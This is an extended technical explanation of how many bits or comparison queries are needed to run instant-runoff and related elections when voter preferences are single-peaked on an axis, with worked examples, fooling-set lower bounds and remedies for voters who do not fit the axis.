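### Collecting a full ranking on a known axis

An organiser who wants full rankings can ask voters to write out the names in order, but with many candidates, voters may find it easier to answer a series of comparison queries. Conitzer's procedure finds a voter's peak by binary search and then fills in the ranking from the top down.

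Suppose the axis is A, B, C, D, E, F and a voter ranks the candidates D ≻ C ≻ B ≻ E ≻ F ≻ A.

1. The organiser asks for three comparisons to find the peak. The voter prefers D to C, E to F, and D to E, so the peak is D.
2. The second choice must be C or E. The voter prefers C.
3. The third choice must be B or E. The voter prefers B.
4. The fourth choice must be A or E. The voter prefers E.
5. The fifth choice must be A or F. The voter prefers F, which leaves A last.

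That is seven queries, the most this procedure can take for six candidates. For m candidates, the maximum is m − 2 + ⌈log m⌉, which is ⌈log m⌉ queries to find the peak plus one for each later place except the last.

The organiser can use fewer queries in the worst case by building the ranking from the bottom. Only an end candidate can come last, so comparing A with F identifies the voter's last choice. The organiser removes that candidate, compares the two new ends, and repeats until one candidate is left. For the same voter, the comparisons are A with F, B with F, B with E, B with D, and C with D. Each one removes the loser, leaving only D after five queries. This method always takes exactly m − 1 queries, or 19 for twenty candidates, where Conitzer's can take 23. No method can guarantee fewer, because there are $2^{m-1}$ possible rankings and distinguishing them requires at least m − 1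 one-bit answers.

Conitzer's order still has advantages. Once it reaches one end of the axis, it can fill in the rest of the ranking without any more questions, so a voter whose favourite is the leftmost of twenty candidates needs only 5 queries instead of 19. It also collects the top choices first. If a voter gives up halfway, the organiser has the part of the ranking that IRV is most likely to use, whereas the bottom-up method would have produced only the candidates the voter likes least. Voters may also find it harder to compare two candidates they dislike at opposite extremes than to choose between two acceptable ones.

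### When distances are known

A full ranking takes far fewer bits to elicit when the candidates have known positions on a scale and every voter ranks them purely by distance. The organiser can then run Conitzer's binary search on the midpoints between candidates.

The earlier example of this search has five candidates, here called A to E, at 0.02, 0.42, 0.46, 0.78 and 0.92. The organiser sorts the midpoints of all pairs of candidates.

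| Pair | Midpoint |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.22 |
| A and C | 0.24 |
| A and D | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.44 |
| A and E | 0.47 |
| B and D | 0.60 |
| C and D | 0.62 |
| B and E | 0.67 |
| C and E | 0.69 |
| D and E | 0.85 |

The voter is at 0.52, but the organiser doesn't know that.

1. The organiser starts near the middle of the list and asks for a comparison of A and E. The voter prefers E, so the voter must be to the right of 0.47.
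2. The next comparison is between C and D. The voter prefers C, so the voter is to the left of 0.62.
3. Only the midpoint at 0.60 is still in doubt, so the organiser asks about B and D. The voter prefers B and must be to the left of 0.60.

No midpoint lies between 0.47 and 0.60, so anyone in that stretch has the ranking C ≻ B ≻ D ≻ E ≻ A.

With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 midpoints, fewer than m². Each query rules out about half of the remaining midpoints, so Conitzer can guarantee at most 2⌈log m⌉ queries. The exact number is often a little lower. For example, 16 candidates have 120 midpoints, which divide the line into 121 stretches, so seven queries are enough instead of eight.

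Known distances almost remove the reason for a live vote in IRV. With sixteen candidates, left-or-right questions take up to 5.9 bits per voter, while seven comparisons give the organiser a voter's whole ranking. With 64 candidates, the figures are 9.2 bits and 11 comparisons. Both methods use O(n log m) bits, but with known distances everyone can answer at the start and leave, and a computer can run all the eliminations immediately. On a road or a price scale, the organiser could even ask voters for their own positions and work out their rankings from those.

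The method needs both the exact positions and voters who really do rank by distance. An axis that fits every voter isn't enough. Conitzer gives an example with three voters:

- A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D
- B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A
- C ≻ B ≻ A ≻ D

All three rankings fit the axis A, B, C, D, but no set of positions can produce them. The second voter prefers D to A and the third prefers A to D, so the second must be farther to the right. But the second also prefers B to C while the third prefers C to B, so the second must be farther to the left. An organiser can check a sample of rankings for contradictions like this before relying on distances.

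Knowing that voters rank by distance also helps little if the organiser doesn't know the distances. Conitzer proves that collecting everyone's ranking can then take at least nm/2 comparisons, even if the organiser knows the order of the candidates. For sixteen candidates, that is an average of at least eight per voter.

### Finding the median candidate

Finding the median candidate takes fewer bits than finding the IRV winner, because the organiser needs only the voters' peaks. Escoffier and colleagues put the figure at ⌈log m⌉ bits per voter, or four for sixteen candidates. Voters answer questions in only one stage, so none has to wait for an elimination.

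The saving depends heavily on the candidates being on a line. Dey and Misra (2016), in *Elicitation for Preferences Single Peaked on Trees*, study the same task on trees, looking for a weak Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate whom no other candidate beats. On a line, O(n log m) comparison queries are enough. On a star, where every candidate but one connects only to the centre, the number of queries must grow in proportion to nm. If k separate paths can cover the tree, O(nk log m) queries are enough. A few branches therefore add relatively few queries, but a tree with branches everywhere loses most of the saving.

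An organiser may want the full majority ranking as well. Escoffier and colleagues find the median first and then ask all the voters to compare its two neighbours. The majority's choice takes second place. The voters then compare the nearest unplaced candidates on each side, and repeat this until every candidate has a place. For the five-member budget committee, whose median was 30, the members would compare 20 with 40, then 20 with 50, then 10 with 50.

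These questions look like the ones in an IRV count, but every voter answers all of them. The committee would send 30 bits, 15 for the peaks and 15 for the comparisons. If all five members submitted full single-peaked rankings instead, they would send 20 bits, and the organiser could work out the majority ranking from those. Full rankings never take more bits, whatever the number of candidates, because the questions take ⌈log m⌉ + m − 2 bits per voter, which is never less than the m − 1 bits for a ranking. (Escoffier and colleagues also count the organiser's messages to the voters, which doubles the number of bits in their protocol.) Collecting full rankings is the better choice here, and it also lets the organiser count them by another rule.

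### Fewer questions in ordinary elections

Worst-case figures assume that the weakest candidate always has close to an average share of the votes. Real contests usually have some candidates with very little support. In the Australian count with ten candidates, the first candidate eliminated could have had up to a tenth of the 93,663 votes, or 9,366, but actually had 229.

In *Single Transferable Vote*, Ayadi, Ben Amor, Lang and Peters (2019) looked for practical savings of this sort. Their protocol in effect gives each voter a ballot whose length depends on how the count goes. According to de Panafieu and colleagues, it performs better in practice than the original progressive protocol but has the same worst-case growth rate.

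#### Removing safe losers together

When several weak candidates have fewer votes combined than the next candidate, removing them together saves questions as well as rounds. If all the candidates are tied, no such group exists, so this doesn't improve the worst case.

On a known axis, each supporter of a removed candidate needs to send only one bit, even when several candidates are removed at once. Suppose a voter's current choice, X, is removed along with several others. If we delete the others from the voter's ranking first, the ranking is still single-peaked with X at the top. The voter's next choice must therefore be right beside X on the shortened axis, so it is the nearest surviving candidate to X's left or right.

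Suppose five candidates lie on the axis in the order A, B, C, D, E, and forty voters give them 16, 2, 3, 1 and 18 votes. B, C and D have 6 votes in total, fewer than A, so all three can be eliminated together. Each of their six supporters then chooses between A and E, which takes six bits and one round.

Removing the three candidates one at a time could take longer, with nine answers over three rounds and the same winner. D goes first, and D's supporter might choose C. B goes next, and both of B's supporters might also choose C. C then has six votes and is eliminated, so all six voters have to answer. Removing the group together never makes a voter answer an extra question. A voter with survivors on both sides would have to answer at least once anyway, and one with survivors on only one side doesn't have to answer.

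#### Shorter ballots instead

Ayadi and colleagues also tested the usual alternative to a live vote, letting voters rank only their top few candidates. They used simulated rankings and five real elections. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, each real election had the same winner at every ballot length, which makes short ballots look safe.

Five elections were too few to show how often shortening ballots changes the winner, and the results from a larger collection were less reassuring. Tomlinson and colleagues shortened the ballots from 168 real elections, most of which had originally used IRV, and found that the winner depended on ballot length in a quarter of them. Only one election had as many as three different winners, but when they drew new sets of ballots at random from the same elections, some had four, five or six.

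Short ballots don't use especially few bits either. With sixteen candidates, there are 3,360 ways to rank three of them, so each three-place ballot carries 11.7 bits. The progressive protocol needs at most 8.5 bits per voter without any axis, and it always finds the true IRV winner. Oakland's ballots have three places, Alaska's four and New York City's five. Elections of that size can't easily keep voters online during the count, which is a better reason for short ballots than saving bits.

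If preferences are single-peaked on a known axis, a voter's top three candidates must form one of 14 unbroken stretches of that axis, and the voter can order each stretch in four ways. That gives 56 possible ballots, or 5.8 bits each, about the same as the ceiling for left-or-right questions. The two methods take similar effort from the voter, but only the live vote guarantees the correct winner.

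Longer ballots are more reliable. Tomlinson and colleagues also simulated voters who rank candidates by distance on a line, and found that ballots with room for more than half the candidates almost always elected the same winner as full rankings. With sixteen candidates, that means at least nine names, which take 11 bits even when encoded using the axis. If the organiser also knows the candidates' positions, seven comparisons, at one bit each, are enough to recover each of these voters' full rankings, so a shortened ballot would use more bits to collect less information.

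## Why no other protocol can save much more

With sixteen candidates on a known axis, left-or-right questions take at most 5.9 bits per voter. To show that no other protocol can do much better, a proof has to cover every possible protocol, including those that ask questions such as "Does your favourite have an even number?" The usual proof relies on the fact that, in any protocol, a voter's answer can depend only on that voter's own ranking and on the answers so far.

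### Mixing two profiles

The transcript of a vote is the list of all the bits voters send, in order. Suppose two profiles, P and Q, lead to the same transcript. We make a mixture by giving each voter either their ranking from P or their ranking from Q. The mixture must then lead to the same transcript as well:

1. The organiser knows nothing at the start, so the first question is the same in every case. The voter who gets it answers the same way in P and in Q, and therefore also in the mixture.
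2. The organiser has now heard the same answer in all three cases, so the next question is the same too. Again the answer does not depend on which of the two rankings the voter holds.
3. This continues until the end, when the organiser has the same transcript and has to declare the same winner.

If P and Q have the same winner but some mixture of them has a different one, a correct protocol must give P and Q different transcripts. A fooling set is a family of profiles that all have the same winner, where any two can be mixed to produce a different winner. Each profile in the set therefore needs its own transcript. A protocol that never uses more than b bits has at most $2^b$ transcripts, so b must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the set's size.

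*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) presents this "mix and match" argument for two people, and *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules* (Service and Adams, 2012) presents it for elections with many voters.

For example, suppose four voters choose between candidates 0 and 1, with ties going to 0. Candidate 0 wins all six profiles in which each candidate gets two votes. In any two of these profiles, some voter supports 0 in one and 1 in the other. Changing only that voter's ranking in the first profile makes candidate 1 win by three votes to one. The six profiles are therefore a fooling set, and since log 6 is about 2.6, every protocol needs at least three bits. A fooling set gives a lower bound, which may be below the true minimum. Here the true minimum is four bits, because the fourth voter decides the result when two of the first three support candidate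 1.

### A fooling set on an axis

De Panafieu and colleagues build their single-peaked fooling set from one ranking for each peak. A voter with peak c ranks c first, then everyone to the left of c, then everyone to the right, going from nearest to farthest on each side. Each peak has the same number of voters, at least three. The profiles in the set differ only in which voters have which peak. Any mixture of these profiles, which takes each voter's ranking from one of them, is still single-peaked on the same axis, so a protocol designed for that axis must also give a correct result for the mixture.

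With four candidates and twelve voters, every profile in the set looks like this:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Ties go to the candidate with the smaller number. All four candidates start with three votes, so candidate 3 goes out and candidate 2 gets those votes. Now 0 and 1 tie for last place, so 1 goes out and 0 gets those votes. The last two candidates, 0 and 2, have six votes each, and 0 wins on the tie-break.

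Any two different profiles from the set give at least one voter different peaks. The next table shows, for every possible pair of peaks, what happens when that one voter moves from one peak to the other.

| Voter moves | First count for 0, 1, 2, 3 | First two out | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0, then 3 | 1 |
| From 0 to 2 | 2, 3, 4, 3 | 0, then 3 | 2 |
| From 0 to 3 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0, then 2 | 1 |
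| From 2 to 1 | 3, 4, 2, 3 | 2, then 3 | 1 |
| From 3 to 1 | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 3, then 0 | 1 |
| From 2 to 3 | 3, 3, 2, 4 | 2, then 0 | 1 |

Candidate 0 loses every time, though it would still win if a voter moved from 1 to 3 instead of from 3 to 1. We need only one mixture with a different winner, and we can always get the right direction by choosing which of the two profiles to start from.

To count the profiles, we divide the 12! orders of the voters by the 3! orders within each of the four groups:

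$$\frac{12!}{(3!)^4}=369{,}600.$$

The logarithm is about 18.5, so every protocol needs at least 19 bits on some profile. Left-or-right questions need at most 31 bits, 24 for the first choices and 7 for later answers.

#### Why it works for more candidates

The same construction works whenever the number of candidates is a power of two. Every voter ranks the candidates to the left of their favourite above those to the right, so votes always move left. With eight candidates, 7's votes go to 6, 5's to 4, 3's to 2 and 1's to 0. The even-numbered candidates are then tied, and 6's votes go to 4 and 2's to 0. Finally, 4 loses the tie against 0.

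Moving one voter breaks this pairing. Suppose a voter's peak is c in one profile and d in another, with c to the left of d.

- If c is odd, move the voter from d to c. Candidate c now has one vote more than its group and outlasts everyone who still has an ordinary group's votes. The candidates to the left of c are odd in number, so when they pair off from the right, 0 has no partner. Everyone else left in the count then has more votes than 0, and 0 goes out.
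- If c is even, move the voter from c to d. Candidate c is now one vote short and goes out first. If c is 0, that already changes the winner. Otherwise c's votes go to c − 1, who is odd-numbered and now safe, and 0 again has no partner.

If m is not a power of two, we can put the extra candidates at the right-hand end and make them nobody's first choice. They are eliminated immediately because they have no votes, and the argument applies to the rest. This lowers the bound by less than one bit per voter.

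#### The size of the set

With ℓ voters at each peak, n = ℓm and the set has $n!/(\ell!)^m$ profiles. Stirling's formula approximates log a! by a log a − a log e. The terms with log e cancel, which leaves

$$\log\frac{n!}{(\ell!)^m}\approx n\log n-n\log \ell=n\log m.$$

The approximation improves quickly as the groups grow. For four candidates, where log m is 2, the exact floor is 1.54 bits per voter with 12 voters, 1.91 with 120 and 1.99 with 1,200.

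Since left-or-right questions take O(n log m) bits, the communication complexity of IRV on a known axis is Θ(n log m). In a large election, the lower bound is almost exactly the number of bits needed to collect everyone's first choice, so a better protocol could save at most the number of bits used for the later answers. With sixteen candidates, that is 1.9 of the 5.9 bits per voter.

### A larger set without the axis

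When voters may hold any ranking, the progressive protocol takes up to O(n(log m)²) bits. If a better general protocol existed, knowing the axis might seem to save bits only because the progressive protocol is inefficient. This was still possible in 2005, when Conitzer and Sandholm found matching upper and lower bounds for nine of the eleven voting rules they studied, but not for IRV or for maximin, a rule based on head-to-head votes.

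De Panafieu and colleagues closed the gap for IRV with a fooling set in which later choices vary as well as first ones. It again uses ties to eliminate candidates in the order m − 1, m − 2, …, 1. Each vote then counts, in turn, only for candidates numbered lower than everyone ranked above them. The list of these candidates is the ranking's signature. The rankings 2, 4, 3, 0, 1 and 2, 0, 1, 3, 4 both have the signature 2, 0, as do ten other rankings of five candidates.

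For each signature, the construction keeps one representative, the ranking that puts high-numbered candidates as early as the signature allows. For the signature 2, 0 it is 2, 4, 3, 0, 1. To build the fooling set, we start with all profiles in which every possible ranking occurs equally often and replace each ranking with its representative. With three candidates and twelve voters, this gives the following profile, in every possible arrangement of the voters:

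| Signature | Representative | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 4 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 4 |
| 2, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 |

All three candidates have four votes, so 2 goes out. Candidates 0 and 1 then have six each, and 0 wins.

In every round of a representative profile, all voters who do not support the highest-numbered active candidate have that candidate as their next choice. This makes no difference while the active candidates are tied, because the highest-numbered one always goes out. But any two profiles in the set have a mixture in which, in some round, another candidate is one vote short and goes out instead. The highest-numbered candidate then receives those votes, and any others that become free, and wins. For example, if one voter moves from 0, 2, 1 to 1, 2, 0, the first count is 3, 5, 4. Candidate 0 goes out, and 2 wins by 7 to 5.

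With four or more candidates, no single axis fits all these rankings. Candidates 0, 1 and 2 each have supporters who rank 3 second, so 3 would have to be next to all three on the axis, but a candidate can have at most two neighbors on a line.

For a fixed number of candidates m and a growing number of voters n, the lower bound per voter approaches the progressive protocol's upper bound. As m grows, the total for all voters grows like n(ln m)²/2 if all logarithms are natural, or about 0.35n(log m)² bits. The communication complexity of unrestricted IRV is therefore Θ(n(log m)²), and de Panafieu and colleagues show that the same holds for IRV-Average.

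### How much the axis really saves

The table gives the bits per voter in the worst case for very large electorates, ignoring rounding.

| | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No axis, best possible protocol | 2.7 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 43.4 |
| Known axis, left-or-right questions | 2.6 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 16.0 |
| Known axis, floor for any protocol | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

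In each column, left-or-right questions use fewer bits than any protocol could guarantee without the axis. Knowing the axis saves a factor of order log m, which grows slowly. Even with 1,024 candidates, it still leaves slightly more than a third of the communication.

The electorates in the first row are very large because the construction uses every ranking equally often, so the number of voters must be a multiple of m!. With eight candidates this means at least 40,320 voters, and every general protocol then needs about 5.2 bits per voter on some profile, compared with at most 4.2 for left-or-right questions. With sixteen candidates the construction needs about 21 trillion voters, while the single-peaked set needs only 48.

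#### Other ways to break ties

Both fooling sets use a tie-breaking rule that favours smaller numbers, but the growth rates do not depend on that rule. De Panafieu and colleagues add a few voters whose ballots settle every tie the same way. On an axis, they add one voter with peak m − 1, two with peak m − 2, four with peak m − 3, and so on, doubling each time. These voters also rank the left side first, so their ballots fit the axis.

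This takes 2^m − 1 extra voters, and the original groups must have at least 2^m voters each. For sixteen candidates, the total is more than a million voters. Without an axis, m(m + 1)/2 extra voters are enough, or 136 for sixteen candidates.

### What the bounds leave open

For single-peaked preferences, the upper bound for left-or-right questions is still higher than the lower bound for any protocol. The first choices take n log m bits, and the later answers take up to about n ln m more. Since ln m is about 0.69 log m, the upper bound's leading term is about 1.7 times the lower bound's.

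The floor may be too low, because the single-peaked set uses only one ranking per peak and so leaves out the choice between left and right. The three-candidate case supports this. All four representatives in the table above fit the axis 0, 2, 1, so that fooling set also works for voters on a known axis. It gives a floor of 1.92 bits per voter in large electorates, which equals the upper bound for left-or-right questions. Those questions are therefore essentially the best possible with three candidates, and knowing the axis saves nothing in the worst case over letting voters name their next choice.

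The exact number of bits the best protocol needs is mostly unknown. For twelve voters and four candidates on an axis, it is somewhere between 19 and 31. De Panafieu and colleagues recommend finding exact results for small elections, so that voting platforms could use protocols tuned to them. Such results would help an organiser with eight candidates more than further theorems about growth rates.

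The bounds also describe the worst case, and the profiles in both fooling sets produce ties in almost every round. To say how many bits a protocol needs on average, we would have to know how likely each profile is.

#### Allowing mistakes

The fooling-set argument applies to protocols that always find the right winner. It applies even when an organiser already knows every ranking and only wants to publish a proof that candidate 0 won, which voters check against their own rankings. If every voter accepted the same proof in two profiles of a fooling set, every voter would also accept it in a mixture of the two where 0 loses. Each profile therefore needs its own proof, so the longest proof needs at least as many bits as the lower bound.

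A protocol that uses random choices and is sometimes wrong can use less communication than the bound. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* illustrates this with two people who each hold a string of bits and want to know whether the strings are identical. To be certain, they must exchange at least a thousand bits when the strings are a thousand bits long. But if they can make random choices together and accept a small risk of error, a fixed number of bits is enough for strings of any length. They can pick a new random set of positions each time, add up their own bits there, and compare whether the totals are odd or even. If the strings differ, each comparison reveals it half the time, so after ten comparisons the chance of missing it is about one in a thousand.

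The fooling sets don't settle whether IRV allows a similar saving. Even if it does, an organiser may not want a protocol that occasionally elects the wrong person.

Another way to reduce communication is to accept a winner who is nearly right. Service and Adams show that this helps under the Borda rule. Voters place each candidate in one of several equal segments of their ranking instead of giving an exact position. With 40 segments, this takes six bits per candidate and finds someone whose score is within 10% of the winner's, however many candidates there are. It helps much less under the Bucklin rule, which elects the candidate who is among the top k choices of a majority of voters for the smallest k. Accepting a score within any fixed factor of the best then reduces communication by at most a constant factor. IRV doesn't give candidates an overall score, so an organiser would first have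 to decide what "nearly right" means.

### Electing several winners

STV, the multiwinner rule, fills k seats. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota, usually just over n/(k + 1) votes. That candidate's supporters keep only part of their voting weight, which moves to their next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, STV eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes.

De Panafieu and colleagues adapt the unrestricted fooling set to STV by ending each signature at the first of the k lowest-numbered candidates. While more than k candidates are active and tied, none has more than n/(k + 1) votes, so none reaches the quota. The high-numbered candidates are eliminated one by one, and the last k win the seats. For a fixed number of seats, this gives a lower bound of order n(log m)². The paper states a matching upper bound, so the communication complexity of STV is Θ(n(log m)²).

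The upper bound can fail when votes can have fractional weight, because a candidate with few votes can then have many supporters. Suppose 300 voters are filling two seats with a quota of 101, and a candidate wins a seat with 103 votes. If the supporters share the surplus equally, each keeps 2/103 of a vote. All 103 may next prefer the weakest remaining candidate, then the next-weakest once that candidate is eliminated, and so on. Together they add only two votes to each candidate's total, but all 103 have to answer again after each elimination. In larger elections this can go on for almost as many rounds as there are candidates, so the progressive protocol can exceed the stated bound. The problem doesn't arise if the count transfers the surplus as whole votes.

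When preferences are single-peaked on an axis of candidates, each later answer still needs only one bit, whether the voter's current choice was elected or eliminated. But de Panafieu and colleagues do not prove a multiwinner bound for single-peaked preferences, and even with shorter answers, the same 103 voters would still have to reply in round after round.

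## What goes wrong when voters do not fit the axis

If some voters do not fit the axis, the left-or-right protocol still produces a winner, but it may be the wrong one.

A small change to the election with eighteen voters is enough to cause a mistake. In the original, de Panafieu and colleagues gave candidate 4 three supporters with the ranking 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 0, and candidate 3 won by 10 to 8. Suppose these three voters have the ranking 4 ≻ 0 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 instead. Their two favourites stand at opposite ends of the axis, so they do not fit it. The other fifteen voters stay as they were. A count of the true rankings now goes like this:

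| Count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 goes out |
| Second | 6 | | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 goes out |
| Third | 9 | | 5 | 4 | | 3 goes out |
| Fourth | 9 | | 9 | | | 0 wins on the tie-break |

The protocol goes wrong when candidate 4 is eliminated. Candidate 4 is at the right-hand end, so the organiser moves 4's three votes to candidate 3 without asking anyone. Candidate 3 then has seven votes instead of four, so candidate 2 is eliminated instead of candidate 3, and candidate 3 wins by 10 to 8 as before. Yet candidate 3 would lose to candidate 0 head-to-head by 11 to 7.

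Nobody gave a false answer. The organiser received the same 61 bits in the same order as in the original election, so nobody could detect the mistake from the transcript.

Fewer than three such voters are enough. The next table shows the true result when some of 4's supporters have the new ranking and the rest keep the old one.

| Supporters of 4 with the new ranking | True final count | True winner | Protocol's winner |
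|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 beats 0 by 10 to 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 and 3 tie at 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 beats 0 by 10 to 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 and 2 tie at 9 | 0 | 3 |

### Choosing between two unwanted neighbours

The organiser can also misplace a vote after asking about it. For example, one of candidate 1's two supporters in the original profile might instead rank the candidates 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 0. When 1 is eliminated, the organiser asks this voter to choose between 0 and 2. The voter ranks both below 3 and 4 but prefers 2 to 0, and so truthfully answers "right".

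Candidate 2 then has 6 votes and 0 has 5. Candidate 4 is eliminated next, then 0. All of 0's votes move to 2, who beats 3 by 11 to 7. In a true count, the voter's ballot would have gone to their second choice, 4, who would have tied with 3 for a round. Candidate 4 would still have been eliminated, but the ballot would then have moved to 3, who would have won by 11 to 7. The voter prefers 3 to 2, so answering truthfully led to a worse result for them.

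This voter at least knows that the question left out the right answer. Supporters of an end candidate are not asked a question, so they may never learn where their votes went.

### When the margins are large enough

A misplaced vote does not always change the winner. The error lasts only while the wrong candidate is active, and the voter's next answer may correct it. If the voter with 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 0 had ranked 0 above 2, the answer would have been "left" and 3 would have won, as in a true count.

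The organiser can sometimes be sure of the result even when some voters do not fit the axis. Suppose there are at most v of these misfit voters and every voter named a first choice. As long as the eliminations so far have been right, each misfit voter can add one wrong vote to one candidate and take one from another, so the gap between two candidates is wrong by at most 2v. The protocol has found the true winner if the candidate with the fewest votes trails everyone else by more than 2v at each elimination and the winner finishes with more than n/2 + v votes.

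With 10,000 voters and 1% misfits, the gaps must exceed 200 votes. Candidates with few votes will often be closer together than that, but the organiser can treat them as a group if their combined votes trail the next candidate by more than 200. The election with eighteen voters has gaps of one or two votes, so it fails the test even for v = 1.

### Requiring answers that fit

The simplest remedy is to require voters to report preferences that are single-peaked along the axis. Conitzer considers this rule and compares it to auctions of several items in which the organisers restrict the bids people may make. Such auctions may still give better results than selling each item separately. Restricting votes might also have good effects, such as making voters ignore a candidate's charisma. For Conitzer, the main benefit is that the reported rankings contain no majority cycles and so produce a natural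 collective ranking.

The requirement forces some voters to misreport their preferences, and Conitzer calls its merits debatable. The case for it is even weaker under IRV, which doesn't use the majority ranking. The only remaining arguments for it are the saving in bits and the possible benefit of ignoring charisma. In the altered election, 4's supporters would help elect 3, their third choice, over 0, their second. An organiser who adopts this remedy is running a different voting rule, in which a ballot for 4 counts for 3 once 4 is eliminated, and should tell voters so before anyone votes.

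### Letting voters say "neither"

Adding a third answer, "neither", removes both kinds of error. When a candidate is eliminated, each supporter answers "left", "right" or "neither", and anyone who answers "neither" names their favourite active candidate. The organiser must now question the supporters of end candidates too, since their next choice may not be the only neighbour. With these changes, the protocol finds the true IRV winner whatever rankings the voters hold.

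One of three answers takes log 3 bits, or about 1.58. With j active candidates, at most n/j voters have to answer. A voter who wants neither neighbour then picks from the other j − 3 candidates. When only two candidates remain after an elimination, one bit is enough to choose between them. If a share β of the answers in each round are "neither", the total is at most about

$$n\left(\log m+\frac13+\sum_{j=4}^{m}\frac{\log 3+\beta\log(j-3)}{j}\right).$$

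This is slightly too high for an end candidate's supporters, who choose between one neighbour and "someone else", unless more than half of them want someone else.

With sixteen candidates, the bound is 6.8 bits per voter if nobody answers "neither". Plain left-or-right questions take 5.9 bits, and having voters always name their next choice takes 8.5. The bound rises to 7.1 if a tenth of the answers are "neither", and at about 55% it is no better than naming. For large m, the total number of bits is O(n log m + βn(log m)²), which grows smoothly from the single-peaked rate to the general one as β increases.

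In small elections, a "neither" option saves few bits compared with names. In whole bits, the original eighteen-voter election takes 66 with a "neither" option and 69 with names, while the altered election takes 68 with either method.

"Neither" could also mean that a voter dislikes both neighbours, so a better question is "Do you prefer candidate 0, candidate 2 or someone else still in the running?", followed by a list of the remaining candidates. For candidates at either end of the axis, the organiser could instead tell supporters where their votes are going and set a deadline for objections. Most supporters wouldn't need to reply, but the organiser couldn't tell whether a voter who didn't reply agreed or missed the message.

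### Checking full rankings

Conitzer gives a similar remedy for an organiser who wants every voter's full ranking. The organiser first questions the voter as if the ranking were single-peaked, which gives a provisional ranking. The voter then compares the first candidate in it with the second, the second with the third, and so on. If all m − 1 comparisons confirm the order, the ranking is correct. If any fails, the organiser starts again with an ordinary sorting method.

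Questioning and checking take O(m) queries, and sorting takes O(m log m). If a share α of voters do not fit the axis and must be sorted, the average is O(m + αm log m) queries per voter.

For twenty candidates, questioning and checking together take at most 42 queries per voter, compared with 69 for merge sort. If a share α of voters are misfits and need a merge sort after failing the check, the average is at most 42 + 69α queries. By this comparison of limits, the check is worthwhile with up to 39% misfits, or up to 16% for ten candidates. For five candidates, questioning and checking take up to ten queries, while merge sort takes at most eight. An organiser can do somewhat better by reusing earlier answers when a check fails.

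If the organiser doesn't know the axis, Conitzer's method uses one voter's ranking to shorten the questioning of another. Both voters have to fit the axis for this to work. If each voter independently fails to fit with probability α, both fit with probability (1 − α)², and the average number of questions per voter becomes O(m + (2α − α²)m log m). Conitzer suggests using the previous voter's ranking each time, because reusing the ranking of a single voter who doesn't fit could spoil the method for almost everyone else.

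Checking a ranking also removes most of the advantage of knowing the distances between candidates. With sixteen candidates at known positions, finding a ranking takes seven comparisons, and confirming it takes fifteen more.

#### The left-wing voter with a friend

Much of the provisional ranking can be wrong even when a voter almost fits the axis, as an example from Conitzer shows. Eight candidates are numbered 1 to 8 from left to right. A very left-wing voter is friends with candidate 5 and ranks the candidates 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 5 ≻ 4 ≻ 6 ≻ 7 ≻ 8. Swapping 5 and 4 would make this ranking fit the axis.

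The binary search for the voter's peak goes as follows:

1. The organiser asks for a comparison of 4 and 5. The voter prefers 5, so the search discards candidates 1 to 4, including the voter's three favourites.
2. The voter prefers 6 to 7, which leaves 5 and 6.
3. The voter prefers 5 to 6, so the search returns 5 as the peak.

The rest of the procedure gives 5 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 6 ≻ 7 ≻ 8. This ranking puts the voter's true favourite fifth, and three of the seven checks fail. Conitzer's averages therefore apply when a few voters do not fit the axis, but they do not help when most voters almost fit it, a case Conitzer leaves open.

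In a live IRV vote, this voter would cause far less trouble by naming a favourite. Their ballot would start with 1 and could move correctly to 2 and then to 3. It would go to the wrong candidate only if 1, 2 and 3 had all been eliminated while 4 and 5 were both still active. An organiser who suspects that even a few voters do not fit the axis should therefore ask voters to name their favourite at the start, and use binary search only for budgets and similar scales.

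### Checking a sample first

An organiser could also collect full rankings from a random sample of voters and use left-or-right questions only if nearly all the rankings fit the axis. Dey, Nath and Shakya (2019), in *Testing Preferential Domains using Sampling*, study what such a sample can show. It cannot give an exact count of misfit voters. Distinguishing one misfit from two in the electorate requires a sample proportional in size to the number of voters, because a smaller sample will usually contain no misfits.

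A sample of rankings can show whether few or many voters are misfits if there is a gap between the two possibilities, such as at most 2% misfits or at least 10%. The sample size needed then does not depend on the number of voters. When the organiser doesn't know the axis, the bound on sample size that Dey and colleagues prove contains a factor of 2^m m² log² m, where m is the number of candidates. This factor is over a million for ten candidates. If the axis is known, the problem is the same as an ordinary opinion poll, because each sampled ranking either fits the axis or doesn't. About 1,070 rankings are then enough to put the estimated share of misfits within three percentage points of the truth 95% of the time.

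Misfit candidates are harder to detect. Dey and colleagues prove that the sample must grow in proportion to n even to tell a perfectly fitting profile from one in which many candidates have no proper place on any axis. A small sample will miss the few voters whose rankings rule out every axis. This matters less for IRV than it may seem, because those few voters can misplace only their own votes.

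The greater weakness is that even a good sample may not estimate the number of misfits precisely enough. If 2% of 1,070 sampled voters do not fit the axis, the true share is probably between 1% and 3%. In an electorate of 100,000, that could mean 3,000 misfits, and the organiser would need gaps of more than 6,000 votes to be sure of the result. Misfits may also cluster among one candidate's supporters, as they do in the altered election. A candidate with 3% of first choices would have only about 32 supporters in the sample.

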